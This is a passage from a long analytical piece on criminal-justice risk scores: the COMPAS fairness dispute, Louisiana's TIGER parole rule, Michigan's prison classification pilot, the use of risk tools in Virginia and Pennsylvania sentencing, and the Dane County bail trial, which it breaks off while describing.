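The evidence before the court was mixed. The state cited a summary of studies that put the tool's predictive validity between 0.50 and 0.73, a range from guessing to moderate accuracy on the usual AUC scale. A 2007 review for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners. A 2010 California study found that the general reoffending scale met the conventional standard of 0.70 but the violence scale did not. New York's study reported 71% accuracy. Abrahamson also cited research in which four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did. The majority said it was in no position to judge the science.

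Two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica had published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), a study of defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica compared each defendant's score with their arrest record over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have a low score (47.7%, against 28.0% of Black defendants).

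Northpointe replied that the reporters had used the wrong test. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. A judge could therefore draw nearly the same conclusion from such a score whatever the defendant's race.

Both sets of figures were correct. They conflicted because the rate of recorded reoffending in the data was higher among Black defendants (about 51%) than among white defendants (about 39%). To see why, suppose a tool rates 1,000 people in each of two groups, and half of Group A and a fifth of Group B go on to reoffend.

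| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 300 of 500 | 120 of 200 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 200 of 500 | 80 of 800 |
| Share of "high risk" ratings that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 40% | 40% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated high risk | 40% | 10% |

A "high risk" rating is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be rated high risk in Group A as in Group B. To remove that gap without missing more reoffenders in either group, the tool could wrongly rate 320 of the 800 people in Group B who would not reoffend as high risk. Then only 120 of that group's 440 high-risk ratings would be correct, or 27%, compared with 60% in Group A.

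Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, derived the general relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If p is the share of a group that reoffends, V the share of "high risk" ratings that are right and S the sensitivity, the false positive rate is

p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × S

If two groups have the same V and S but a different p, their false positive rates must differ, unless everyone the tool rates high risk reoffends or it rates no reoffenders high risk. With the Broward figures, the formula gives false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 24% for white defendants, almost exactly what the reporters found. Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved a similar result in 2016 for scores that give probabilities.

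This limits what a judge can do about the disparity. If she has information showing which high-scoring defendants are harmless, she can override their scores and improve every figure at once. Without it, she can only apply a different threshold to each race, which would make the same score mean different things depending on a defendant's race and would probably be unconstitutional. The warning required in Wisconsin describes the dispute but doesn't include the information she would need.

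### Lay people against COMPAS

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, then at Dartmouth College, tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than people with no training. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), they divided 1,000 Broward defendants into sets of 50. Participants recruited online each read short descriptions of the defendants in one set. The descriptions gave sex, age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. Participants then predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, and learned after each answer whether they were right.

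Individual participants averaged about 62% accuracy. A majority vote among the 20 people who had read the same set raised accuracy to 67%, compared with 65% for COMPAS on the same defendants. A formula using only age and number of earlier convictions also reached about 67%. The pooled human votes also showed the racial gap. They wrongly predicted reoffending for 37% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 27% of the white ones, although participants were not told the defendants' race.

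The result reflects badly on a commercial product, but it does not show that a judge would match COMPAS. A judge decides alone, so the 62% figure is more relevant, and she gets no immediate feedback. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that feedback can matter a lot for predictions of violent reoffending, which only about 11% of the defendants in that part of the study committed. People were right about 83% of the time with feedback and about 60% without it, while COMPAS was right about 89% of the time.

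Predicting that no defendant would commit a violent crime would also have been right about 89% of the time. The participants' accuracy suffered because they expected far too much violence, but they soon learned from feedback that it was rare. A judge could learn this more simply if the report gave the actual rate of violent reoffending, which a bar on a scale from one to ten does not show.

Algorithms also did better than people when Lin and colleagues supplied a longer list of risk factors, so having more information may not by itself make a judge more accurate than a score. These experiments suggest that a judge who works from the same facts as the tool will be about as accurate at best.

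Overrides could still be useful, because COMPAS was wrong about 35% of the defendants in Dressel and Farid's study. But a judge would need real knowledge about particular defendants to find such errors, and nobody could find all of them, because whether a person reoffends depends partly on what happens later.

### Louisiana's binding score

Louisiana has removed most of that discretion. Its score is called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). According to an April 2025 investigation by ProPublica and the New Orleans newsroom Verite News, the state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed it about a decade earlier with a $1.75 million federal grant. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, said it was meant to identify the prisoners most likely to reoffend and give them counselling, therapy and job training. Parole officials began consulting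 the score in 2018, as one factor among many.

In 2024 Louisiana's legislature abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after 1 August of that year. For most people already in prison, a separate law allows a parole hearing only if TIGER rates them as low risk. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prison population, have moderate or high risk ratings, though some of them would not be eligible for parole anyway. Seven national experts told the reporters that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude large parts of its prison population from parole.

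Two months before Calvin Alexander's hearing in September 2024, prison officials wrote to tell him that he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and his daughter had prepared a room for him. He had served more than half of a 20-year sentence on drug charges, with a clean disciplinary record, and had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment.

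Most of TIGER's inputs are facts about a prisoner's past that he cannot change, including his crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. Revocations weigh heavily in the score. After a 1994 conviction for drug possession, Alexander had once broken the terms of his parole by drinking and staying out past curfew. Nothing he did in prison could lower his score, and none of the inputs ProPublica lists would reflect that he could barely see.

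Tony Marabella, a former judge who sat on the parole board until 2024, said he gave more weight to a prisoner's disciplinary record and self-improvement programmes than to the score, and considered whether the warden or the victims supported release. The board no longer holds hearings for prisoners with a moderate rating, so it cannot weigh these factors in their cases.

Alonzo Allen had the same TIGER score as Alexander and a similar criminal history, but he came before the board in 2021. His warden praised his work on his addiction. A board member, Alvin Roche' Jr., asked him, "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" Allen said it was, and the board voted unanimously to release him. The new law rules out this kind of decision. Almost four years later, Allen was working full time as a truck driver and had not broken the terms of his parole. His success doesn't prove that the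 board was good at spotting the tool's errors, since many people with a moderate rating never reoffend.

The board can still refuse parole to someone whom TIGER rates as low risk, and the new law makes refusal easier by requiring a unanimous vote for release. But the board cannot override a score that is too high. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard a score whether it is too high or too low.

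This is more worrying because TIGER was originally meant for placing people in counselling programmes. Admitting someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway wastes a place in a class, but if the same rating cancels a hearing, that person may spend extra years in prison. A threshold between "low" and "moderate" that suits counselling placements could be far too cautious for deciding who gets a hearing.

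The law will also make TIGER's mistakes harder to find, because the state will seldom see how prisoners with moderate or high ratings behave on parole.

### The state's defence and the constitutional question

Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, argued that the board received so many unrealistic applications that it could not prioritize the prisoners who most deserved release. ProPublica countered that the board heard 40% fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. This is limited evidence against his claim, because the board could have heard fewer cases while applications piled up. The board's chair, Sheryl Ranatza, said in a statement that the governor's reforms would "enhance public safety".

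Governor Jeff Landry argued more broadly that lenient release policies return unreformed criminals to the streets. ProPublica countered with the corrections department's own figures, in which 40.3% of people who served their full sentences reoffended within five years, compared with 22.2% of those released on parole. If the board chose well, some of that gap would be expected, because it was trying to release the people least likely to reoffend. Parole supervision may also have helped. The figures don't separate these two effects, but they also don't support the idea that the board was releasing the highest-risk people.

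The board paroled an average of 32 people a month in 2023, but only six a month after the law took effect in August 2024. TIGER accounts for only part of the drop. Between 1 August and 13 December, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores. But the law also required the unanimous vote and a longer clean disciplinary record, and Landry had appointed five of the board's seven members. Prisoners who are denied parole at a hearing must now wait five years to apply again instead of two.

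Several legal scholars told ProPublica that the rule may be unconstitutional, because a state may not increase a punishment after the crime. Sonja Starr of the University of Chicago argued that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of the sentence, and that prisoners who lose it because of their score can do nothing to regain it. Earlier Supreme Court decisions leave the outcome open. In *California Department of Corrections v. Morales* (1995) and *Garner v. Jones* (2000), the court allowed states to lengthen the wait between parole hearings for people already in prison, but it asked whether a change created a significant risk of longer imprisonment. Cancelling the hearing seems more likely to create that risk than delaying it.

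### Michigan's prison classification pilot

On 1 December 2026, Michigan's Department of Corrections is due to start testing a system that predicts violence by prisoners and helps assign them to security levels. The department developed the system with Recidiviz, a non-profit technology organisation that works with criminal justice agencies in 19 states, and will try it at selected men's prisons before considering wider use. Mathews (2026) reprints the department's release in *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*.

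The state holds about 32,000 people and has four general security levels, numbered I, II, IV and V. People at higher levels have less freedom of movement and closer supervision. Those at lower levels may have more access to vocational training and higher education, so a prisoner mistakenly placed at too high a level can lose the chance to learn a trade as well as some freedom within the prison.

Staff already use a standard form for this. A policy of the Michigan Department of Corrections requires them to screen prisoners to determine the appropriate security level, and generally leaves it to a Security Classification Committee, appointed by the warden, to initiate transfers. The Michigan Administrative Code's *Section R. 791.4401* describes classification as a determination "based on the experience of correctional administrators" and lists factors that they may consider. The change therefore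 replaces one structured procedure with another, and the old one explicitly included staff judgement.

It is unclear how much of that judgement will remain. The department did not explain in its release whether the committee can depart from the new tool's recommendation, or how it must justify an override. FOX 2's *A.I. being used in Michigan prisons to reduce inmate violence* reports that prisoners will receive a security level based on the system's determination. This might mean that staff must follow the determination, or only that they normally will.

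Unlike TIGER, the tool will use real-time data for continuing reviews. The current system relies on information that staff collect on a schedule. Heidi Washington, the department's director, said the aim is to match security levels to prisoners' "current behaviors and needs". If the tool does this, good behavior could lower a prisoner's rating, but a single disputed misconduct report could also raise it quickly. He would then need someone with the authority to check the report and correct the rating.

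The department expects the system to predict future violence about 30% more accurately. Cartwright (2026) points out in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that the announcement does not explain how the figure was calculated. Suppose 200 prisoners will commit an assault next year and the current form identifies 80 of them. A 30% improvement could mean that the new tool identifies 30% more, or 104. It could also mean that the tool misses 30% fewer, 84 instead of 120, and so identifies 116. The tool could easily achieve either result by rating many more prisoners as dangerous, so the claim means little without the number of false alarms.

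The pilot may not settle the matter either, because the classification affects the outcome it is meant to predict. If a prisoner in Level V attacks nobody, the tool may have overestimated his risk, or the close supervision may have prevented an attack. To find out which, the department would need to compare similar prisoners at different security levels, or similar prisons with and without the tool.

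## Felony sentencing in Virginia and Pennsylvania: how judges used the scores

Virginia was the first American state to build a risk score into its sentencing guidelines, according to *Judging Risk*. Its Sentencing Commission records every felony sentence, so researchers could measure how judges responded to the score. The score changed some sentences, but it did not detectably reduce incarceration or reoffending among nonviolent offenders. Pennsylvania introduced a score in 2020, and nearly all the judges a researcher later interviewed ignored it.

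### Where the score enters Virginia's guidelines

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, the state also set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Virginia's sentencing commission built a risk tool for this purpose and launched it statewide in July 2002 (Stevenson and Doleac 2019, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*).

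The tool covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who have no violent convictions and for whom the guidelines recommend jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for facts such as sex, age, employment, marital status and criminal record. Being under 30 adds 13 points, more than the nine added for having been in jail or prison five or more times as an adult. The Commission set the cutoff so that about a quarter of offenders would score below it.

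The judge receives the worksheets under a cover page that shows the recommended range of sentences. Just below the range is a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which is ticked if the offender scored below the cutoff. A tick means the offender is recommended for diversion, which is probation or another sentence without custody, or a shorter jail term for someone who would otherwise go to prison. The score is on a later page, and the file does not include the reoffending rate for people with that score.

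Judges in Virginia may sentence outside the recommended range, but they must explain why in writing. If the box recommending diversion is ticked, they can divert the offender without an explanation. The original range still applies, so they can also impose a prison term within it without giving a reason. The state therefore learns little about why judges reject its advice to divert.

The Commission built a separate tool for people convicted of rape or sexual assault and launched it in July 2001. It predicts rearrest within five years for a sex offence or another crime against a person. Depending on how high the offender scores, the top of the recommended range rises by 50%, 100% or 300%, and the form has no option for recommending a shorter sentence.

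### Sentences on either side of the cutoff

Low-scoring offenders tend to have shorter criminal records, so judges might treat them leniently without looking at the box. To isolate the effect of the tick, Stevenson and Doleac used a method called regression discontinuity, comparing people who scored just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups are nearly alike except that only one has the box ticked, so a sudden jump in sentences at the cutoff is probably due to the tick.

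Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that officials lowered the scores of offenders they liked by a point or two, which would have made the comparison misleading. Age, race, recent convictions and recommended sentences were all similar on both sides of the cutoff.

Nonviolent offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023), which supplements the later journal version, reports almost the same percentage difference in sentence length, equal to about 1.75 months. The sex offender tool also had an effect. People just above its lowest cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, and their sentences were about 34% longer.

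Judges diverted only 44% of the nonviolent offenders whom the tool recommended for diversion. They also diverted 16% of those it didn't recommend, even though this generally meant writing an explanation. Near the cutoff, a recommendation raised the diversion rate by only about 6 percentage points, so judges would probably have diverted many of the 44% without it.

### No net fall in incarceration or reoffending

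To measure the tool's overall effect, not just its effect on people near the cutoff, Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after its introduction for eligible and ineligible offenders. Suppose that the share going to jail or prison fell from 80% to 72% among eligible offenders and from 70% to 67% among the others. The three-point fall in the ineligible group must have some other cause, so the method attributes only five of the eight points in the eligible group to the tool. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the tool. In the real data, their trends had not diverged in the years before its introduction.

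The tool produced no detectable net change in the share of nonviolent offenders going to jail or prison, or in how long they stayed, but it did affect who went. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. The Commission had designed the tool only to identify people who could safely avoid custody, but judges seem to have treated not being identified as a reason to sentence more harshly.

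This may explain why another study of Virginia sounds more positive. Tulane University's press release *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes an analysis of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions, in which judges using the scores gave low-risk offenders much less jail time. There could still have been no net change if other offenders received more. The tool is a checklist of points, although the release calls it artificial intelligence.

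Moving prison terms from low-risk to high-risk offenders should still have reduced crime, because the people most likely to reoffend would spend more time in prison. Stevenson and Doleac looked for this reduction by counting new felony convictions within three years of sentencing for everyone in each group, including people who spent part of that time in prison. Comparing whole groups largely avoids the problem of selective labels, because it doesn't require guessing how a particular prisoner would have behaved if released.

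Stevenson and Doleac found no reliable reduction in reoffending. In 2019 they estimated that it rose by about one percentage point. In the later supplement, the estimated rise is about 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. When they counted the three years from release instead of sentencing, reoffending rose by about 1.6 points, compared with a rate of 15% before the tool. In the published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), they conclude that the tool brought no detectable gains in public safety or reductions in incarceration.

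The tool's influence also faded. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. Judges diverted 45–50% of low-risk offenders in the early years and 35–40% in the later ones. They may have tried the tool and found it unhelpful, or they may have paid less attention as the effects of training and novelty wore off.

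### How a tool for longer sentences led to shorter ones

The sex offender tool could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences for rape became about 24% shorter after its introduction, and the share of people convicted of rape who were incarcerated fell by five percentage points. Judges gave longer sentences to offenders with high scores, but their greater leniency towards those with low scores outweighed this.

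The tool ranked offenders but gave no reoffending rates, so judges could not have learned from it that rapists reoffend less often than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges a political defence if someone they had sentenced leniently reoffended. Virginia's legislature decides every eight years whether to reappoint each judge, and several judges told the researchers that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

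This remains a hypothesis, and it fits some offences better than others. *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, a separate paper by Stevenson and Doleac, reports that sentences for sexual assault rose sharply. One possible reason is that the state also began using the risk score to calculate the recommended sentence for sexual assault, but not for rape. A low score might then have protected judges in rape cases, while a high score raised the recommended sentence in sexual assault cases.

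### Leniency towards the young

Stevenson and Doleac explain the disappointing results on reoffending mainly by judges' unwillingness to imprison young people as readily as the score implied. Offenders under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted than older offenders with the same score and recommended sentence, both with and without a tick. In the supplement, young people's sentences were almost a quarter shorter than those of older people with the same score, recommended sentence and judge.

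The researchers simulated sentencing as if judges had always followed the tool. In the simulation, defendants with a ticked box received no custody, and everyone else received a sentence that depended only on the risk score and the recommended sentence.

| Change after the tool arrived | What judges did | Simulated full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Incarceration of under-23s, relative to older offenders | up 4 points | up 15 points |
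| Sentence length of under-23s, relative to older offenders | up about 12% | up about 45% |
| Incarceration of Black offenders, relative to white offenders | no detectable change | up 3.7 points |

The tool made sentencing harsher for young offenders, but judges prevented most of the increase that full compliance would have brought. The simulated effects of full compliance depend on how strictly compliance is defined. Across four versions in the supplement, the relative rise in incarceration for young offenders ranges from 8 to 16 points. Full compliance would also have reduced the overall share of eligible offenders going to jail or prison by 7 to 19 points in three of the four versions, but increased it by about 5 points in the fourth.

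Courts have long treated immaturity as a reason for blaming an offender less, and Virginia's score doesn't measure blame, so a judge can agree that a 20-year-old is high risk and still think that he does not deserve prison. If the only purpose of a sentence were to prevent new crimes, the judges' leniency toward young offenders would be a serious mistake. A 20-year-old thief is more likely to reoffend than a 45-year-old with the same record, so imprisoning the older man instead of the younger one would prevent fewer crimes.

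Some of the evidence supports this reading. Judges also diverted women and unemployed people more often than others with the same score, which looks more like mercy than a different prediction. Stevenson and Doleac built their own risk model and found that judges did not depart from the official score when their model gave a different result. Judges could still have been correcting errors using information that neither model included, but the recorded facts show no sign of it.

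The sentences alone cannot show whether a judge knowingly accepted a higher risk or underestimated it. The state could find out by printing the reoffending rate for the offender's age group on the cover page and asking judges for a short reason when they depart from the advice. If judges remained equally lenient after seeing the rates, their leniency probably wasn't because they underestimated the risk.

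A legislature that shares the judges' view could also change the tool by setting a separate cutoff for offenders under 23. The tool would then recommend more young people for diversion and keep the ranking within each age group. The legislature would be publicly deciding to accept some extra risk, instead of leaving that decision to each judge. Removing age from the tool altogether would discard one of the best predictors of reoffending.

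Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to be reluctant to jail young people at bail hearings too. If so, simulations that show large benefits from replacing bail judges with an algorithm, such as Kleinberg and colleagues', may count some deliberate leniency as bad prediction. That argument is weaker where the law requires judges to consider only the risk of missing court, as in New York.

### Other reasons the tool may have failed

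Offenders who just missed a recommendation for diversion spent more time in custody than those who just qualified, and were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years. The difference was still 6 points after seven years, so any increase in reoffending after release did not cancel out the crimes prevented during custody. This result may not apply to offenders with very high scores, whose sentences rose most.

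The tool may also have been too inaccurate to help much. The supplement reports an AUC of 0.579, not far above guessing. A much more complex model that used many more facts scored 0.591. Stevenson and Doleac consider the official tool sound and point out that it covers only people convicted of similar, fairly minor crimes, who are harder to rank than a mixed group of offenders.

Even so, an AUC this low leaves plenty of room for a reviewer with useful information to improve on the score. It also means that a judge loses less by ignoring the tick than by ignoring a very accurate tool. The score contained some information, since among offenders who stayed out of custody, those in the riskiest tenth reoffended about 14 percentage points more often than those in the safest tenth. It is unclear how much of this information the judges already had.

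### Race and poverty

Virginia's score doesn't include race, but white offenders were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low-risk than Black offenders with the same recommended sentence. Earlier incarceration, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to the racial gap in scores. The Commission later removed employment and marital status from the tool, and Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities, incarceration or reoffending afterwards.

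Across the state, the study found no evidence that the tool widened the racial gap in sentences, although it could not rule out a relative increase of up to about 12% in sentence length for Black offenders. Judges were already sentencing Black offenders more harshly before the tool was introduced, so their higher scores did not necessarily widen the gap.

Their 2019 paper also looked separately at the judges who responded most to the tick, those with an above-average jump in sentences at the cutoff. After the tool was introduced, these judges' sentences for Black offenders rose by about 17% relative to those for white offenders. Black offenders' relative chance of incarceration also rose by about four percentage points, though the evidence for this is weaker. This was partly because Black offenders had higher scores, but judges were also more likely to be lenient towards high-scoring white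 offenders than towards high-scoring Black offenders.

Stevenson and Doleac call this result a red flag but hesitate to generalise from it, because the jump at the cutoff is a noisy measure of how much an individual judge uses the tool, and judges who respond to the tool may differ from the rest in other ways. In the supplement, which covers judges in general, Black offenders received sentences about 12% longer than others with the same risk score, recommended sentence and judge, after adjustment for age, sex, employment and marital status. Judges' freedom to override the tool therefore helped young offenders but did not help Black offenders in the same way.

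Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan (2020) had judges sentence relatively poor and affluent defendants in written case descriptions. According to Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, giving the judges risk information led to harsher sentences for the relatively poor defendants but not for the affluent ones. Stevenson and Doleac mention, as a possible explanation, that the information triggers negative stereotypes about poor people.

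In an experiment like this, researchers can hold the rest of the case constant, which they cannot do with court records. But the judges' answers did not send anyone to prison, so they may have answered less carefully than they would in court. The result still suggests that courts should not assume a score will affect all defendants equally, because the same information can lead a judge to different conclusions about a rich defendant and a poor one.

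### What Virginia's judges said about the tool

Brandon Garrett and John Monahan analysed Virginia's sentencing data from 2016 and surveyed the state's judges for *Judging Risk*. By then, 46% of offenders eligible for the nonviolent tool were rated low-risk, up from the original 25%. The state had raised the cutoff in 2004 and revised the tool in 2013. Judges gave an alternative sentence to 42% of these low-risk offenders, but the rate varied greatly between judges and between courts.

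A large majority of the judges agreed in principle that sentencing should take the risk of reoffending into account. But in survey results cited by Stevenson and Doleac, only half always or almost always considered the score, and 38% relied primarily on their own experience. One judge, who reported paying little attention to the worksheets, told the researchers, "I also don't go to psychics." Some judges did not fully realise that the tool was available, and the state had given them almost no training in it.

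A strong majority also said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to incarceration. Garrett and Monahan found that courts with more local mental health and addiction services tended to use alternative sentences more. A judge may therefore agree that an addicted thief is low risk and still jail him because the nearest treatment programme is full. In the data, this decision looks the same as one made by a judge who distrusts the score, but better training would not change it.

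Rules that address only the judge would miss cases in which the prosecutor and the defence negotiate the sentence. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and many of these included a negotiated sentence. The judge could reject such a deal but then had to hand the case to a colleague. Only about 70% of offenders who seemed eligible for the nonviolent tool had a completed score. Gaps in the data explain part of the shortfall, but Commission staff said that officials were also less likely to fill in the worksheet when a plea deal had fixed the sentence.

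### How objections reshaped Pennsylvania's tool

Pennsylvania's legislature ordered its Sentencing Commission to develop a risk tool in 2010. The result, the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, reached the courts in July 2020. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes how the tool works and why it took so long.

The tool scores offenders from 0 to 18 by adding points for age, sex, current offence and criminal record. An offender under 21 gets five points for age, and one over 49 gets none. The total places the offender in a low, typical or high risk category, based on the chance of a new conviction within three years of release.

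The judge does not see the score or the risk category. A small text box on the guideline form reads "Additional Information" if the offender is low or high risk, and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" is a recommendation that the judge obtain more information, usually a presentence report on the offender's background. The Commission hoped these reports would help judges find people suited to a sentence other than prison.

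One of the Commission's earlier plans was to show judges the risk score and how it compared with other offenders' scores. Between 2017 and 2019, the Commission received more than 100 public statements about the tool, nearly all of them hostile. Critics said it would reproduce racial bias in policing. In response, the Commission hid the scores from judges. It also changed the predicted outcome from rearrest to reconviction, because arrests depend partly on whom the police choose to stop.

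A team from Carnegie Mellon University also reviewed the tool in 2019. It advised the Commission to drop a scale for violent crime that produced too many false positives, and to raise the threshold for the high-risk category. The Commission accepted both suggestions. It rejected the team's suggestions to stop using sex as a factor and to abandon the high-risk category because of its low accuracy.

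These changes made it harder for a judge to punish someone for a high score, but they also left the judge with very little information. The same words appear for the safest offenders and the most dangerous, so a judge who reads "Additional Information" cannot tell which kind is in court. Some judges might guess that it means the offender is dangerous. Judges also cannot override a prediction that the form doesn't show. They can only decide whether to order the report.

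### Why Pennsylvania's judges ignored it

Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, as well as probation officers and current and former Commission staff. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember a case where it had affected the decision to order a report. Five called it "useless" or "worthless".

Pruss's sample is small, and only 17% of the judges she approached took part. She had also campaigned against the use of such technology, and she hired two consultants from an advocacy group to help design her questions. But the Commission's analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports after the tool was introduced. Pruss also argues that judges who agreed to an interview probably knew more about risk tools than most, so the others may have used this one even less. Her interviews cover at most the tool's first three years,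 and it is unclear whether courts still use it in 2026.

Many judges knew very little about the tool. All but two had some misconception about it, such as believing that it showed them a risk score. Several asked Pruss where the recommendation appeared on the form. One did not believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The Commission had planned six months of training, but staff said that the pandemic derailed it. Ordinary judicial training may not have helped much anyway, since one judge was attending an online session in the background during the interview.

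Judges who understood the tool often had no use for its advice about when to order a presentence report. Most already had a habit of their own. Some ordered a report after every trial, some only in serious cases and some almost never. In many counties, including the two largest, the reports contained little that a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant. The tool could change a sentence only if the judge ordered an extra report and found something important in it, and nearly half of the judges did not find the reports helpful.

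Some judges also disliked risk scores in general. About half worried that a score ignores the defendant's humanity, and others mentioned racial bias or said that experienced judges did not need one. One said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Pruss concludes that distrust was not the main cause, because most of the judges wanted more data at sentencing. Four were enthusiastic about other risk tools, but only one of them regularly looked at this tool. Some counties already had a much more detailed assessment from their probation department.

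Pruss calls the judges' behaviour algorithm aversion, but they had no prediction to reject. Over half would have preferred other information, such as the risk category itself or evidence on how different sentences affect reoffending. Their response to the text box is therefore weak evidence of whether they would ignore an accurate and clearly explained score.

Following the advice to request a presentence report could even have harmed the low-risk offenders it was meant to help. A report can take 60 days or longer, and an offender facing a short sentence might spend that time in jail waiting for it. One judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for eight more weeks because of "some computer program". Probation officers feared a surge in requests, because the state had given their departments no extra money to write the reports. The surge did not happen, and one officer said he or she was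 thankful.

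## The randomised trial of a bail risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the bail court in Dane County, Wisconsin, received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score, in a random half of its hearings. This experiment let researchers compare hearings with and without the score, whereas researchers in Virginia had to infer their score's effect from the jump in sentences at its cutoff and from changes over time. In Dane County, the PSA changed some bail decisions, but researchers found no improvement in the accuracy of those decisions or in how defendants behaved before trial.

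### From nine facts to a recommendation

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, developed the PSA from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to the UNM Institute for Social Research's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. The developers wanted a score that would work anywhere in the United States and would not require interviewing the person arrested.

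The nine factors are age, a violent current charge, another charge pending at the time of arrest, earlier misdemeanour convictions, earlier felony convictions, earlier violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, missed court dates before then, and an earlier sentence to jail or prison. Race and sex are not among them. The PSA uses these factors to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* lists what counts towards the flag: a violent current charge, being 20 or younger with such a charge, a pending charge, any earlier conviction, and an earlier violent conviction.

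Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022), which sets rules for courts that use the score, requires the report to show all three results separately, along with the person's result on each factor. A defence lawyer who knows that a clerk wrongly recorded a missed court date can therefore see that it counted.

The PSA gives three results without recommending a decision. A second step, the Decision-Making Framework, combines them with local law, policy and resources to produce advice on release. Local officials such as judges, prosecutors and public defenders jointly choose the recommendation for each combination of scores (*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, 2022). Two counties can therefore give different advice about the same defendant.

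In Dane County, the court mainly chose between a signature bond and cash bail. A defendant with a signature bond paid nothing to leave jail. The county could claim a stated sum if he missed court or broke a condition, but it rarely did. A defendant with cash bail had to deposit the money before he could leave. Some defendants paid and went home, while others with signature bonds stayed in jail because immigration or other authorities had asked the jail to hold them. The court did not use Wisconsin's procedure for refusing bail altogether because it was too burdensome, so high cash bail was the practical way to keep someone in jail.

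State law let the court consider the seriousness of the charge and the defendant's record, but allowed it to set bail only as high as necessary to make the defendant return to court.

### How the court used the printout

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes the hearings, several of which the researchers attended. Each lasted three to seven minutes. The judge, whose title was commissioner, had a computer showing the charges and a police officer's sworn account of the incident. He heard from a prosecutor and a public defender, who might mention that the defendant had a job or family in the county. He therefore had much information that the PSA lacked.

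One commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted the great majority of the hearings. He told the researchers that he looked first at the score for missing court and the missed court dates behind it, then at whether the defendant had a pending case, then at the score for new crime. He paid little attention to the violence flag because a yes-or-no result seemed too coarse. He also gave less weight to the framework's recommendation, which he suspected came from a local debate that hadn't allowed enough time for preparation.

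Hanson liked the tool and believed it improved his decisions. When a researcher asked, he said he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on defendants' behaviour or time in jail.

The lawyers received the printout too, usually only minutes before the session. Hanson often asked them to explain why their recommendations differed from it. The trial therefore tested the broader effect of introducing the score in court, not just the effect of showing it to a judge.

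### Odd and even case numbers

A court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived. The court received the printout for even-numbered cases, and the software blocked staff from printing it for odd-numbered ones. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first statistical paper on the trial, treats this as essentially random assignment. Everyone in court could see the number and would notice a missing printout, and no official the researchers spoke to could think of a way to manipulate the assignment.

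The first year's data contained 2,262 cases, 1,131 with the printout and 1,131 without it. The two groups were similar in race, sex, age and charges, and their average scores for new crime were 3.59 and 3.56 respectively.

One drawback of the method was that someone arrested several times could have a printout at one hearing and none at the next, and the commissioner might remember him. Hanson also said he had become better at guessing what the PSA would have shown in cases without a printout, though he could not be sure of his guesses. If they were often right, the two halves of the trial differed less than the researchers intended, and the trial would understate the score's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited their analysis to first arrests, which addresses the problem of the commissioner remembering defendants but not Hanson's guesses.

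### Agreement rose but accuracy did not

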